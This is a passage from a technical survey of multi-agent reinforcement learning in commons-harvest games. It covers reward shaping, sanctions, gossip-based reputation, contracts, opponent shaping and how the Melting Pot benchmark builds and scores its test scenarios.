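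The agents in the last row are a control. They had no information about the others, and only the scale of their own rewards differed. They still harvested 43 percent more than ordinary learners, and their poorest agent also did better. The 95 percent intervals for 302 and 416 overlap, so part of the gain from a social term may come from easier learning and not from taking other agents into account. Most of the other studies in this section report no such control.

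The method also requires each agent to receive the others' observations and actions during training, which real agents might keep private. The reward estimates match true rewards only if all agents value events alike, and the 50-point fine dominates what the predictor learns. With a 15-by-15 view, the policy-update version still collected several times as much as ordinary learners. With nine agents it collapsed, averaging −3,770, and most of the versions that used true rewards collapsed too.

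### Did the designer write the cooperation in?

Agents can be expected to share when a researcher adds a reward term that favors sharing. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection to group rewards, arguing that researchers who use them assume altruism without explaining how it arises in individuals. The objection also applies to their own method, since they chose the envy and guilt terms and searched for weights that worked.

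One reply is that the terms leave most of the problem unsolved. The inequity formula doesn't refer to patches, regrowth or beams, so agents still had to learn when to hold back. Each term also worked well in one game and poorly or not at all in the other, which would be odd if it simply dictated cooperation. The influence reward specifies even less, because it doesn't take anyone's welfare into account.

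A second reply is that people have such preferences, so it is reasonable to study what they lead to. In the dictator game, a lab test where one person decides how to split a sum with a stranger, most people give away between 10 and 50 percent. Hughes and colleagues built a version with apples, and agents with the guilt term gave some away even though giving could only lower their own return. This supports the formula as a model of behavior but leaves open where the preference comes from. The researchers suggest that evolving agents might answer that.

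Learned incentives are meant to steer agents toward a goal that the designer specifies. Caftory and colleagues want to regulate groups of agents, so for them the harder question is who chooses the measure that defines the goal. They warn that similar methods could be used to manipulate people on digital platforms.

The objection therefore weakens any claim that selfish agents become cooperative on their own, but it matters much less to an engineer who controls every agent and wants the orchard to survive.

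### Can selfish agents exploit the others?

An engineer who controls only some of the agents cannot change the rewards of the rest, and a single selfish agent can severely reduce what the others earn, as Guo and colleagues' tests on the Open map showed. Hughes and colleagues call their agents with the guilt term "quite exploitable", because cooperation required nearly all agents to have it. Someone who owns a single agent would also earn more by leaving the term out, so it may not stay in use if owners choose their own agents' rewards.

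Adding an envy term to the reward partly protects an agent from exploitation, because the agent fines others who harvest heavily. But this relies on Harvest's 50-point fine, and the term would probably offer less protection with Melting Pot's weaker beam.

Another approach is to train agents with varied partners so that they learn when to cooperate. Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish learner with partners that had different social value orientations, then tested it with unfamiliar partners. In games resembling chicken and the stag hunt, it adapted to its partner and in some cases did better with unfamiliar ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned a single policy for every partner and did poorly with unfamiliar ones. None of these tests used a commons harvest map.

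## Sanctions, reputation, contracts and conventions among agents

A group of agents may still learn to spare its orchard when each apple is worth exactly 1 point to whoever eats it, if the agents can see more of what the others do, punish each other or make binding promises. These methods suit agents with different owners, who may not want to publish their agents' rewards or let anyone else adjust them. They overlap with the added reward terms of the previous section, because most of them still reward agents for something, such as punishing others or having a good reputation, and much depends on who provides that reward.

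### The cost of punishing

In the 13-site patch described earlier, with Melting Pot's numbers and seven players, a player who stops a rival from stripping the patch saves its own share of the regrowth, worth about 1.7 apples, and as much for each of the players who did nothing. If chasing and hitting the rival takes as long as picking two apples, the player does better by leaving the job to another player. The same is true for every other player, so nobody stops the rival from stripping the patch.

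Punishment is then a public good, and agents can free-ride by leaving it to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing agents that fail to punish doesn't solve it, because agents can leave that to others too. The problem did not arise in the 2017 harvest environment, where zapping a rival left the zapper better off, but the zapping gave agents no reason to harvest carefully.

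The target also has to learn what the punishment was for, which may be why fines alone had no measurable effect in the laboratory experiments.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn the rules from a shared record. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent learns from all the entries, including those for events outside its view, but agents don't share their rewards or policies.

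Each agent trains a second network on these entries. This classifier, Ψ, takes a picture *o* and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire on seeing it. The agent then gets an extra reward that depends on whether its own shots match the group's habits:

- +*α* if it fires and Ψ(*o*) is at least 0.5;
- −*β* if it fires and Ψ(*o*) is below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not fire.

Early in training, the agents happen to punish some kinds of behavior more than others, without the researchers having chosen which. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the extra reward strengthens it.

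Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on Allelopathic Harvest and on a version of Clean Up with two kinds of waste, in which apples grow only if the group concentrates on removing one kind. They did not test it on commons harvest. In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit and without counting the extra reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading color came to cover, on average, more than half the field.

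The gain must have come from a change in whom the agents shot, because the number of shots stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, free riders and agents that had planted the runner-up color became more likely to be hit than agents that had planted the leading color.

Because the method amplifies accidents, groups can settle on a poor norm. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest converged on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Under the illustrative figures given earlier, an all-blue field would be better for everyone than the starting mix, but an all-red field would give half the players twice as much reward as an all-blue one and the other half no less.

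The method also requires an agent's past behavior to be visible. In both games, an agent's color shows its recent behavior, so a single image is enough to identify a free rider. But in commons harvest, an agent that has just eaten the last apple in a patch looks like any other. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier given short video clips could learn norms about behavior that a single image doesn't show.

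When the record was private, agents in the Clean Up game learned only from punishments they had witnessed. They still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full record. Continuing to train the classifier did more damage. The researchers normally stopped training it after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they let it keep learning, the group's return rose sharply early on and then quickly fell. They suspect that once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of violations and forgets the rule. Another possibility is that stray shots at cooperative agents teach it to recommend punishing those agents.

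Here the designer rewards agents for enforcement, through *α*. In Allelopathic Harvest, *α* was 0.2, so a shot the group would approve of earned a fifth as much as an ordinary berry. An owner who set *α* to zero would have an agent that benefits from others' enforcement without doing any, which is the second-order problem again.

Punishment in these games shows agents what the rule is and gives them a reason to obey it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies only how agents learn rules. Its agents infer them by watching others, without sanctions. They learned norms rapidly from experienced agents, maintained them as the population changed, and converged on shared norms even when there were none at the start. But these agents comply with whatever rules they infer, and the paper leaves open what would motivate a selfish agent to do so.

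### Why a pointless taboo can help

Agents also have to learn how to punish, which means recognizing an offender, catching up with it and aiming. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that a rule with no purpose could help them learn this by giving them more practice. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports the full study.

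In their game, eight agents at a time collect berries of many colors, each worth 4 points. One color is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of its later berries drops to 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop. Berries are plentiful and agents do not compete for them, so the game has no commons problem.

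The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it changed the agent's color in everyone's eyes but its own. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another, with these effects:

| | Target has no mark | Target has a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | −20 | +15 |
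| Target | −35 | −35 |
| Group total | −55 | −20 |

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo on it, because punishment then came soon after the mistake. The group's return was higher with the taboo, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. By the numbers above, a punishment makes up for the points lost to it if it keeps about seven berries from dropping in value from 4 points to 1.

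Adding the harmless berry to the taboos raised returns further for a while. Of ten equal periods of training, groups with the pointless rule had the higher return in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Later in training, these groups also ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though they had twice as many to avoid.

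Köster and colleagues explain this by noting that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule it broke, while obeying each rule requires learning to recognize a particular berry. More rules lead to more violations early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once punishment is swift and reliable, agents quickly learn which berries to avoid.

To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers put each one in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The link between early punishment and later avoidance was strong across the 15 groups with one taboo (a correlation of −0.86 in these tests), but weaker and not statistically significant across the 15 groups with two.

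All of this depends on the 15 points that the game gives a punisher. The game also marks offenders without error. When there were no taboos and agents lost 20 points for every shot, they soon stopped punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how a reward for punishing would arise. They conjecture that if the game also marked agents that let an offender go, others would learn to punish those agents too, but they did not build this in.

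### Reputation spread by gossip

A bad reputation can hurt an agent without anyone firing a shot. Wu and Silva gave each of ten agents in Harvest a running opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1. When agent *i* sees agent *j* do something that fixed rules class as good or bad, it updates its opinion:

*ω*ᵢⱼ = *α* *o*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *α*) *σ*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the old opinion, *α* sets how slowly opinions change, and *σ*ᵢⱼ is +1 or −1. Agent *j* gets −1 for eating one of the last two apples in *i*'s view and +1 for standing next to such an apple and leaving it uneaten. It also gets −1 for zapping an agent in good standing. If *i* sees no apples, every agent in view gets −1.

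Agents then gossip. Each agent replaces its opinion of *j* with the average opinion among all agents within a distance *ρ*, excluding *j* itself, so who gossips with whom changes at every step as the agents move. With *ρ* = 0 there is no gossip, with *ρ* = 5 agents exchange opinions with those nearby, and with unlimited *ρ* every agent exchanges opinions with all the others. For example, if *α* is 0.9 and an agent with an opinion of 0.5 sees *j* eat a last apple, its opinion falls to 0.35. If two neighbors who missed the event still hold 0.5, all three have an opinion of 0.45 after gossiping.

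The opinions affect behavior in two ways. Each agent sees another in yellow or red, depending on whether its opinion of that agent is negative. An agent's reward at each step also includes its own reputation, *E*, which is the whole group's average opinion of it over recent updates.

Groups with reputations collected more than 110 apples per agent, compared with about 50 for the ordinary learners described earlier. They also harvested later in the episode and spent less time in time-outs. Harvests were larger and later when gossip spread more widely, but when everyone shared everything, equality fell below that of the ordinary learners. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then cannot escape it, because every other agent recognizes it and may zap it repeatedly. Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without this loss of equality.

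Gossip accounts for only part of the improvement, since agents that exchanged no opinions also passed 110. Even in that condition, the training program averaged the whole group's opinions of each agent and added the resulting reputation to that agent's reward. An agent that eats 110 apples in 1,000 steps earns 0.11 per step from them, while its reputation can add or subtract up to 1. The agents may have learned mainly to maintain a good reputation, under rules that already specified which apples to leave.

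This arrangement also avoids most of the second-order problem, because the other agents sacrifice nothing when an offender loses reputation. Only zapping requires a sacrifice, since the agent that zaps an offender loses foraging time and gets no reward for it. Wu and Silva compare this to altruistic punishment in people, but the comparison is loose because the zapper also removes a competitor for a while.

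The method assumes that agents report their opinions honestly, and Wu and Silva did not test it with agents that lie. Simple averaging offers little protection against false reports. If six of nine agents hold an opinion of 0.3 about a careful harvester and the other three report −1, the average falls to about −0.13, which puts the harvester in bad standing and lets anyone zap it without losing reputation. Agents competing for the same apples would have a reason to make such reports.

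### Contracts signed before play

With a contract, the offender's fine goes to the other agents, so nobody has to spend time or points on punishing. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents. If all the others accept, the rule binds everyone for the whole game. Otherwise, they play without it. Agents can still choose any action under the rule, but the transfers happen automatically.

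Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma with a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

The contract changes each player's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other does. Both players therefore benefit from signing, because they then cooperate and get −1 instead of −2.

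Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the players see the full state of the game, a single agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total reward it could achieve. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats.

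The proof starts from what the others would accept. Each can refuse and get its payoff without a contract, so the proposer can keep at most

*W*\* − Σⱼ *V*ⱼ

where *W*\* is the best possible total for the group and *V*ⱼ is what each other player *j* would get without a contract. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan by more than a player could gain from it, and that charges the others a fee for signing. A contract that led to a lower total would leave less for the proposer, so a selfish proposer chooses one that is best for the group.

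By the same argument, the proposer gets all of the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total payoff is −2 and the other player would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can keep −2 − (−2) = 0. The other player pays a signing fee of 1 and ends up no better off. Capping the transfers would make the result fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals can break the guarantee, because an agent can use its own contract to steer the game toward a state where it would get a higher payoff by refusing a later offer.

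For Harvest, the researchers wrote the contract and left the agents to settle the size of the penalty, *θ*, between 0 and 10 points. An agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of 5 lost *θ* points, which the other agents shared equally. Any *θ* above 1 makes eating such an apple a net loss. Agents had no beam, and they observed a short list of facts, including the total number of apples left, instead of an image.

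Agents struggled to learn to negotiate and harvest at the same time, and standard training failed in some of the harder games, including Harvest. Christoffersen and colleagues split the training into two stages. Agents first played under random contracts to learn the value of each one, and only then learned to propose and accept them. With four or eight agents, this method did at least as well in Harvest as a single program that controlled all of them, and better than selfish agents without contracts. It did not help with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly interfered with each other. The single program may itself learn poorly because it has to search a huge number of combined actions, so its performance is not a true upper limit.

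The contracts work only because something outside the game detects every violation and enforces every transfer of reward. The experiments roughly tested what happens without this outside enforcement by letting agents give each other reward at any step but not commit to doing so. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that such gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, and in Harvest with four or eight agents, gifts led to lower returns than contracts did. The model also leaves out the cost of enforcement, such as paying inspectors in a real fishery.

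### Taking turns by a shared signal

Agents may not need punishment or promises to cooperate if they can all see the same clock. Danassis and colleagues tested this in the fishery model described at the start. Unlike the apple grid, this model has no map. The fish stock is a single number, and each agent chooses only how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into fishing at each step. An agent observes its own last effort and catch, but not the size of the stock or what the others did.

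The catch per unit of effort is proportional to the stock. One unit of effort catches half a unit of fish when the stock is at the level where it settles without fishing, and a quarter of a unit when the stock is at half that level. A group can therefore earn more by letting the stock recover, but agents that can't see one another have no obvious way to coordinate this.

The researchers gave every agent one more input, a number that counts from 1 to *G* and starts over. The number was unrelated to the fish, and the way agents were rewarded stayed the same. In one group of four with *G* = 4, two agents learned to fish on 1 and 3 and the other two on 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step at about 40 percent effort. In a group of two with *G* = 3, the agents took turns fishing on 1 and 2, and neither fished on 3, which gave the fish time to recover.

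The signal raised the total catch by 258 percent on average across groups of up to 64 agents and a range of stock sizes. It helped most when fish were scarce. With a growth rate of 1, a stock that settles above about 0.79 units per agent survives even if everyone fishes at full effort, while one that settles below 0.5 disappears in a single step. The signal added less than 10 percent to the catch when stocks were well above the 0.79 limit. Below that limit, groups of 32 and 64 agents avoided depleting the stock only when they had the signal.

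The signal doesn't need to match the size of the group. With 32 agents, a count to 16 raised the catch by 263 percent and a count to 48 raised it by 474 percent, perhaps because a longer cycle leaves room for rest periods. The learning method mattered more. The successful agents used PPO. With DDPG, another standard method, the researchers found no sustainable policies with or without the signal.

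Nobody enforces the turns, but each agent learned to keep to them while maximizing its own catch, which suggests that breaking them brought no easy gain. Danassis and colleagues did not add a newcomer trained to exploit the others' rest periods, and they did not try the signal in an apple game. A schedule there would have to cover places as well as times, because an agent must still leave particular apples unpicked during its turn, and a patch that loses its last apple does not recover during the next rest period.

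## Learning rules that take other learners into account

An independent learner does not account for other agents learning from its behavior. If an agent strips every patch it shares, its neighbors learn that someone else will eat any apple they leave, and they start stripping patches too. The agent then collects fewer apples for the rest of training, but its update does not connect this loss to what its neighbors learned from it.

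The methods in this section change how the policy is updated and leave the rewards unchanged. Some also aim for a particular equilibrium, because a repeated game usually has many and some are worse for everyone than others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection and tit-for-tat, in which each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, are both Nash equilibria. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that reaching an equilibrium is therefore not enough.

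### Opponent shaping in one equation

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), its expected return against the other agent's current policy *θ*₂. LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, is a 2018 method that instead increases

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *α* ∂*V*₂/∂*θ*₂

Δ*θ*₂ is the next learning step the other agent would take if it were an ordinary learner, and *α* is the size of that step. The step depends on *θ*₁, so the agent can choose its behavior partly for its effect on what the other learns, which is called opponent shaping.

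Suppose two players repeatedly decide whether to leave an apple for the other. The giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Player 2 gives with probability *x*, and player 1 returns each gift with probability *r* and otherwise gives nothing. Player 1 then earns (3 − *r*)*x* per round and player 2 earns (3*r* − 1)*x*. With *x* fixed at 0.5, player 1 does best by returning nothing. But player 2's next learning step, with step size *α*, changes *x* by *α*(3*r* − 1), so player 2 learns to give more only if *r* is above one-third. If player 1 maximizes its payoff after one such step with *α* = 0.1, its best choice is to return about 83 percent of gifts.

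Shaping can also become a form of exploitation that researchers call extortion. Over many learning steps, *r* = 0.4 is enough to make player 2 give every time. Player 1 then earns 2.6 per round and player 2 earns 0.2, whereas each would earn 2 if both always gave.

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, rewards and learning rule, or a model of them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, add that LOLA's assumptions become inconsistent when the other agent is also trying to shape its co-player's learning.

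### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the need to simulate the other agent's learning step. They used advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects in that situation. They assumed that every agent tries to maximize its own return and favors actions with high expected returns, so an agent can influence others by changing what their actions are worth to them. With several players, agent *i*'s advantage at step *t* becomes

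*A*\*ᵢ(*t*) = *A*ᵢ(*t*) + *βγ* × [Σₖ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*ᵢ(*k*)] × Σⱼ *A*ⱼ(*t*)

The sum in brackets covers the agent's own advantages at all earlier steps *k*. The last sum covers the other agents' advantages at the current step, and *β* sets the weight of the added term.

Suppose leaving an apple has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +0.4 for the others combined, with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.99. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the new advantage is −0.5 + 0.99 × 2 × 0.4, or about 0.29, so the agent becomes more likely to leave such apples. If they add up to −2, the new advantage is about −1.29, and the agent becomes less likely to leave them. Mohamed and colleagues also included other agents' prospects in the policy update, but with a weight that did not depend on how well the agent itself had done.

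In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also proved that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, good or bad, so it can't move a group out of an equilibrium of overharvesting.

The agent for Melting Pot's Open map was a transformer, a type of neural network that can use earlier observations, trained on the game's images. Each training game had five copies of the current agent and two earlier versions of it. Training used the other players' rewards to estimate their advantages, but the finished agent acts only on what it observes. The experiments took 24 hours on one graphics processor.

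Five copies of the agent then played alongside two unfamiliar bots in two scenarios. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an exploiter's score, the agent scored 1.78 and 1.48, an average of 1.63. No other method averaged more than ordinary PPO's 0.94, and PPO agents trained on the group's summed rewards averaged 0.39. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

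The agents' behavior depended on *β*. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the version that scored 1.63, the agents guarded bushes, zapped anyone who approached and harvested with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the map on set paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush. These agents earned the most as a group, but greedy partners could exploit them, and they did poorly in the test scenarios. The winning agents therefore resemble the armed agent that defended a territory in the 2017 experiments more than a group that shares its apples.

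In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs. They had to rebuild the method because its authors had released no code for that experiment. They did not retest the harvest result.

### Steering toward an efficient equilibrium

Other methods aim for an equilibrium that is good for the group. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring their recommendation if the others follow theirs. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the game of chicken with the payoffs from the earlier table. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4.

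Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both players behave alike has each yielding half the time, for an average payoff of 2. A signal can instead pick at random among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and advise each player accordingly. A player advised to yield expects 2 whether or not it follows the advice, because its opponent is equally likely to yield or not. A player advised not to yield knows the other will yield, so it gets 4 by following the advice and 3 by ignoring it. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each averages about 2.67. The repeating count in the fishery experiments coordinated agents in a similar way.

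Phi-Actor-Critic has no such signal and relies on swap regret instead. This is the amount an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. In a finite repeated game, if every player's average swap regret shrinks to zero, their combined play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Some of these are wasteful or unfair, so the method also looks for a high total return:

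maximize Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ, subject to *M*ᵢ ≤ 0.15 for every agent *i*

Here *Q*ᵢ is agent *i*'s expected return and *M*ᵢ is the size of its predicted regret. If an agent's regret exceeds the limit, the penalty on that regret grows. During training, a central network uses information from all the agents to predict how much each would gain from every alternative action. Maximizing the total return is close to training on shared rewards, but the limit on each agent's regret is meant to discourage outcomes in which one agent sacrifices its own return for the others.

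The researchers trained seven agents on the Open map for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps and repeated this five times. They compared the method with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central value network, and QMIX, which combines the agents' action values into one value for the group.

| Method | Group return | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return × equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 ± 3 | 0.74 | 99 ± 3 |
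| MAPPO | 117 ± 8 | 0.82 | 95 ± 8 |
| QMIX | 94 ± 25 | 0.60 | 59 ± 18 |

Phi-Actor-Critic's return was 15 percent higher than MAPPO's but less evenly shared, and the difference between their scores on the combined measure was within the variation in those scores. The comparison included no independent learners, and the paper reports no tests with unfamiliar partners. It reports low regret during evaluation, but that figure is an estimate from the method's own central network, so it is weak evidence that no agent could gain by grabbing apples.

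The researchers also reduced the images to 68 by 68 grayscale pixels, showed agents the last four images together and repeated every action for four steps. An agent that chooses to step forward can therefore cross four squares and eat every apple on the way, which makes it hard to spare particular apples in a patch five squares wide. Because of these changes, the totals can't be compared directly with results from the standard game.

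In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) also maximize a group objective but give less weight to agents that already expect high returns. In one version, an agent expecting 10 points counts about three times as much as one expecting 30. The researchers report higher group returns and fairer outcomes in Clean Up and commons harvest than with equal weights. Their proof of convergence treats the game as fully cooperative. At the resulting equilibrium, no agent can improve the group objective by changing its policy alone, but an agent might still increase its own return by defecting.

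### Learning how partners learn

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to influence what others learn without access to the others' parameters, rewards or learning rules. Each agent remembers a series of games in which its partner keeps learning, and it maximizes its return over the whole series. Because partners update their policies on batches of games, one action has only a small effect on what they learn. The method adds up these effects across the batch so they are not lost.

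In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each made it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more. A population of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, while one that also included ordinary learners reached cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the mixed-population result with their own reconstruction of the method.

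Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player version of Clean Up. Pairs of learning-aware agents earned more reward than pairs trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. When a learning-aware agent played with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner did more of the cleaning but still earned more reward than it did with agents trained by the earlier methods. The agents had met all these kinds of partner in training. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every training sample covers a series of the partner's updates. Ordinary learners starting from scratch would have learned too slowly even in this small game, so the researchers set them up differently.

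In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the only game they studied, Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate without a separate group of ordinary learners. Their agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to infer their partner's strategy from its moves. The agents learned to adapt within a 100-round game. This made them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other led to cooperation. When the researchers told agents which partner they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

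Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, tested agents that infer other players' goals from their moves and plan a response. With unfamiliar partners, these agents adapted faster than the comparison methods. The games were grid versions of the stag hunt and chicken, not commons harvest.

### Why two-player results may not carry over

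In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shaping with three to five players in repeated games with two actions. A shaping agent generally improved the group's total return, but its advantage over ordinary learning shrank as the number of players grew. Shaping worked particularly poorly in games where most players had to cooperate before anyone benefited, and adding more shaping agents did not help there. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups did best when about a third of the players were shaping agents, because a larger share of them exploited the remaining players too heavily.

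One likely reason is that each player has less influence in a larger group. In a two-player game, each agent has only one other agent to respond to. With seven harvesters, each player's return depends on six others, so one agent's restraint has little effect on what a neighbor learns.

Rewarding or punishing one particular player is also harder. An agent that defects against its only partner harms no one else, but if it strips a patch to punish one of six neighbors, the other five lose apples too. The Advantage Alignment formula has a similar limitation. It adds together all the other players' advantages, so an agent that has done badly because of one greedy neighbor becomes less generous toward all six.

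A repeated prisoner's dilemma offers the same payoffs every round, so two players can return to cooperation after a few defections. But in a commons-harvest environment, retaliation can destroy a patch of apples for the rest of the episode.

It can be difficult to influence how another player learns, even in a two-player game, once the players have to move around a map. Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a network to discover its own update rule. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner ended up cooperating in 93 percent of rounds against an agent using this rule, which cooperated in only 16 percent. But in a two-player grid game about collecting coins, the discovered rule was almost identical to ordinary learning. The researchers think the form they allowed the rule to take was probably too limited, and they leave Harvest and Clean Up to future work.

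These difficulties may help explain why the best Advantage Alignment agents guarded bushes. Zapping affects only the intruder, and it protects the apples for a while even if the intruder learns nothing from it.

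## How Melting Pot builds and scores a test

The Advantage Alignment agents that earned the most as a group did poorly once unfamiliar bots joined them. Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, so they may score highly in training only because they suit each other. For example, two agents that always pass each other on the left never learn what to do when another agent approaches on the right.

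Leibo and colleagues, who introduced Melting Pot in 2021, found this problem in two of their coordination games. Prosocial agents, which train on the group's average reward instead of their own, scored about as well in training as selfish agents with the same design. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial agents' scores were closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so partners that defected could exploit them.

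Researchers usually test an image classifier on pictures it has never seen. An equivalent test for a game-playing agent takes more work, because building a new test environment is like designing a new computer game. In a game with several players, however, new partners are enough to change the task, so researchers can reuse one map for many tests.

### Substrate + background population = scenario

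Leibo and colleagues build each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, by combining a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical side of a game: its map, objects and rules. The background population consists of pre-trained bots that the agents under test have never encountered. Each scenario has a fixed number of places for the agents under test, which make up the focal population.

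Researchers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They can add extra rewards or let agents see each other's observations and rewards. During the test, each agent gets only its own observations. The cooking games have an optional extra reward that makes the task easier to learn, but researchers must switch it off for testing.

The main restriction is that researchers may not train agents on the scenarios or with the bots in them. Melting Pot is open source and anyone can download the bots, so this rule depends on researchers' honesty.

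The agents' networks also stop learning before the test begins. An agent can still adapt during an episode because its policy can depend on everything it has seen and done so far. For example, it might start cleaning the river after noticing that nobody else is. Since the agents already know the map, a scenario measures how well they handle new partners rather than new surroundings.

### The focal per-capita return

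The main score is the average return of the focal agents:

*R̄* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

Here *m* is the number of focal agents, and *R*ᵢ is still the return of player *i*. The marker *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot, so the sum excludes the bots' returns. The expectation E[…] averages over both the choice of players and the chance events in the game.

One scenario on the Closed map of commons harvest has two focal agents and five bots. Suppose that in one episode the focal agents earn 40 and 20 apples, and the bots earn 10, 10, 5, 5 and 0. The focal per-capita return is (40 + 20)/2 = 30, while the average for all seven players is 90/7, or about 12.9. The score would still be 30 if one focal agent had earned 60 and the other nothing, or if the bots had earned nothing.

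Agapiou and colleagues chose not to use the total return of all players because some of the suite's games are purely competitive. In those games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the total is always zero.

### Resident, visitor and universalization tests

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. These scenarios test whether a group's way of cooperating holds up when a few unfamiliar bots join. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents share the map with three bots that eat apples but never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at once, so that apples grow too fast for the bots to eat them all before the cleaners get back to the field.

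In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal agents can recognize and adapt to the bots' conventions. In one Allelopathic Harvest scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. The four can't turn the field red, so they do best by accepting a green field.

Adapting well does not always mean cooperating. In another Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat, so the focal agents score highest by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the bots. Some of the 2021 scenarios have equal numbers of focal agents and bots, and so fall between the two modes.

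A good score in one scenario can also be hard to interpret. In a Territory scenario, eight focal agents share the map with a bot that does nothing. The group may do well because it handled the unclaimed land peacefully, or because no agent noticed it was free. A companion scenario puts one focal agent among eight such bots. If the agent doesn't claim more land there either, it probably didn't notice the opportunity in the first scenario.

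Universalization tests use no bots and give every player the same trained policy, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In Clean Up, copies of an agent that only eats do badly because the river stays dirty, and copies of an agent that only cleans do badly because they never pick the apples.

This test needs no bots, so researchers could easily include it in training, and it would then no longer measure how agents handle something new. Leibo and colleagues kept it to help diagnose failures. In one chemistry game, for example, agents trained with a method called OPRE scored well in training and in the other tests but poorly among copies of themselves. Some had specialized and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

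### Why a fixed division of labor scores badly

Specialists can also fail in ordinary scenarios because the program draws a policy for each focal place independently. The same agent can therefore fill several places while another fills none.

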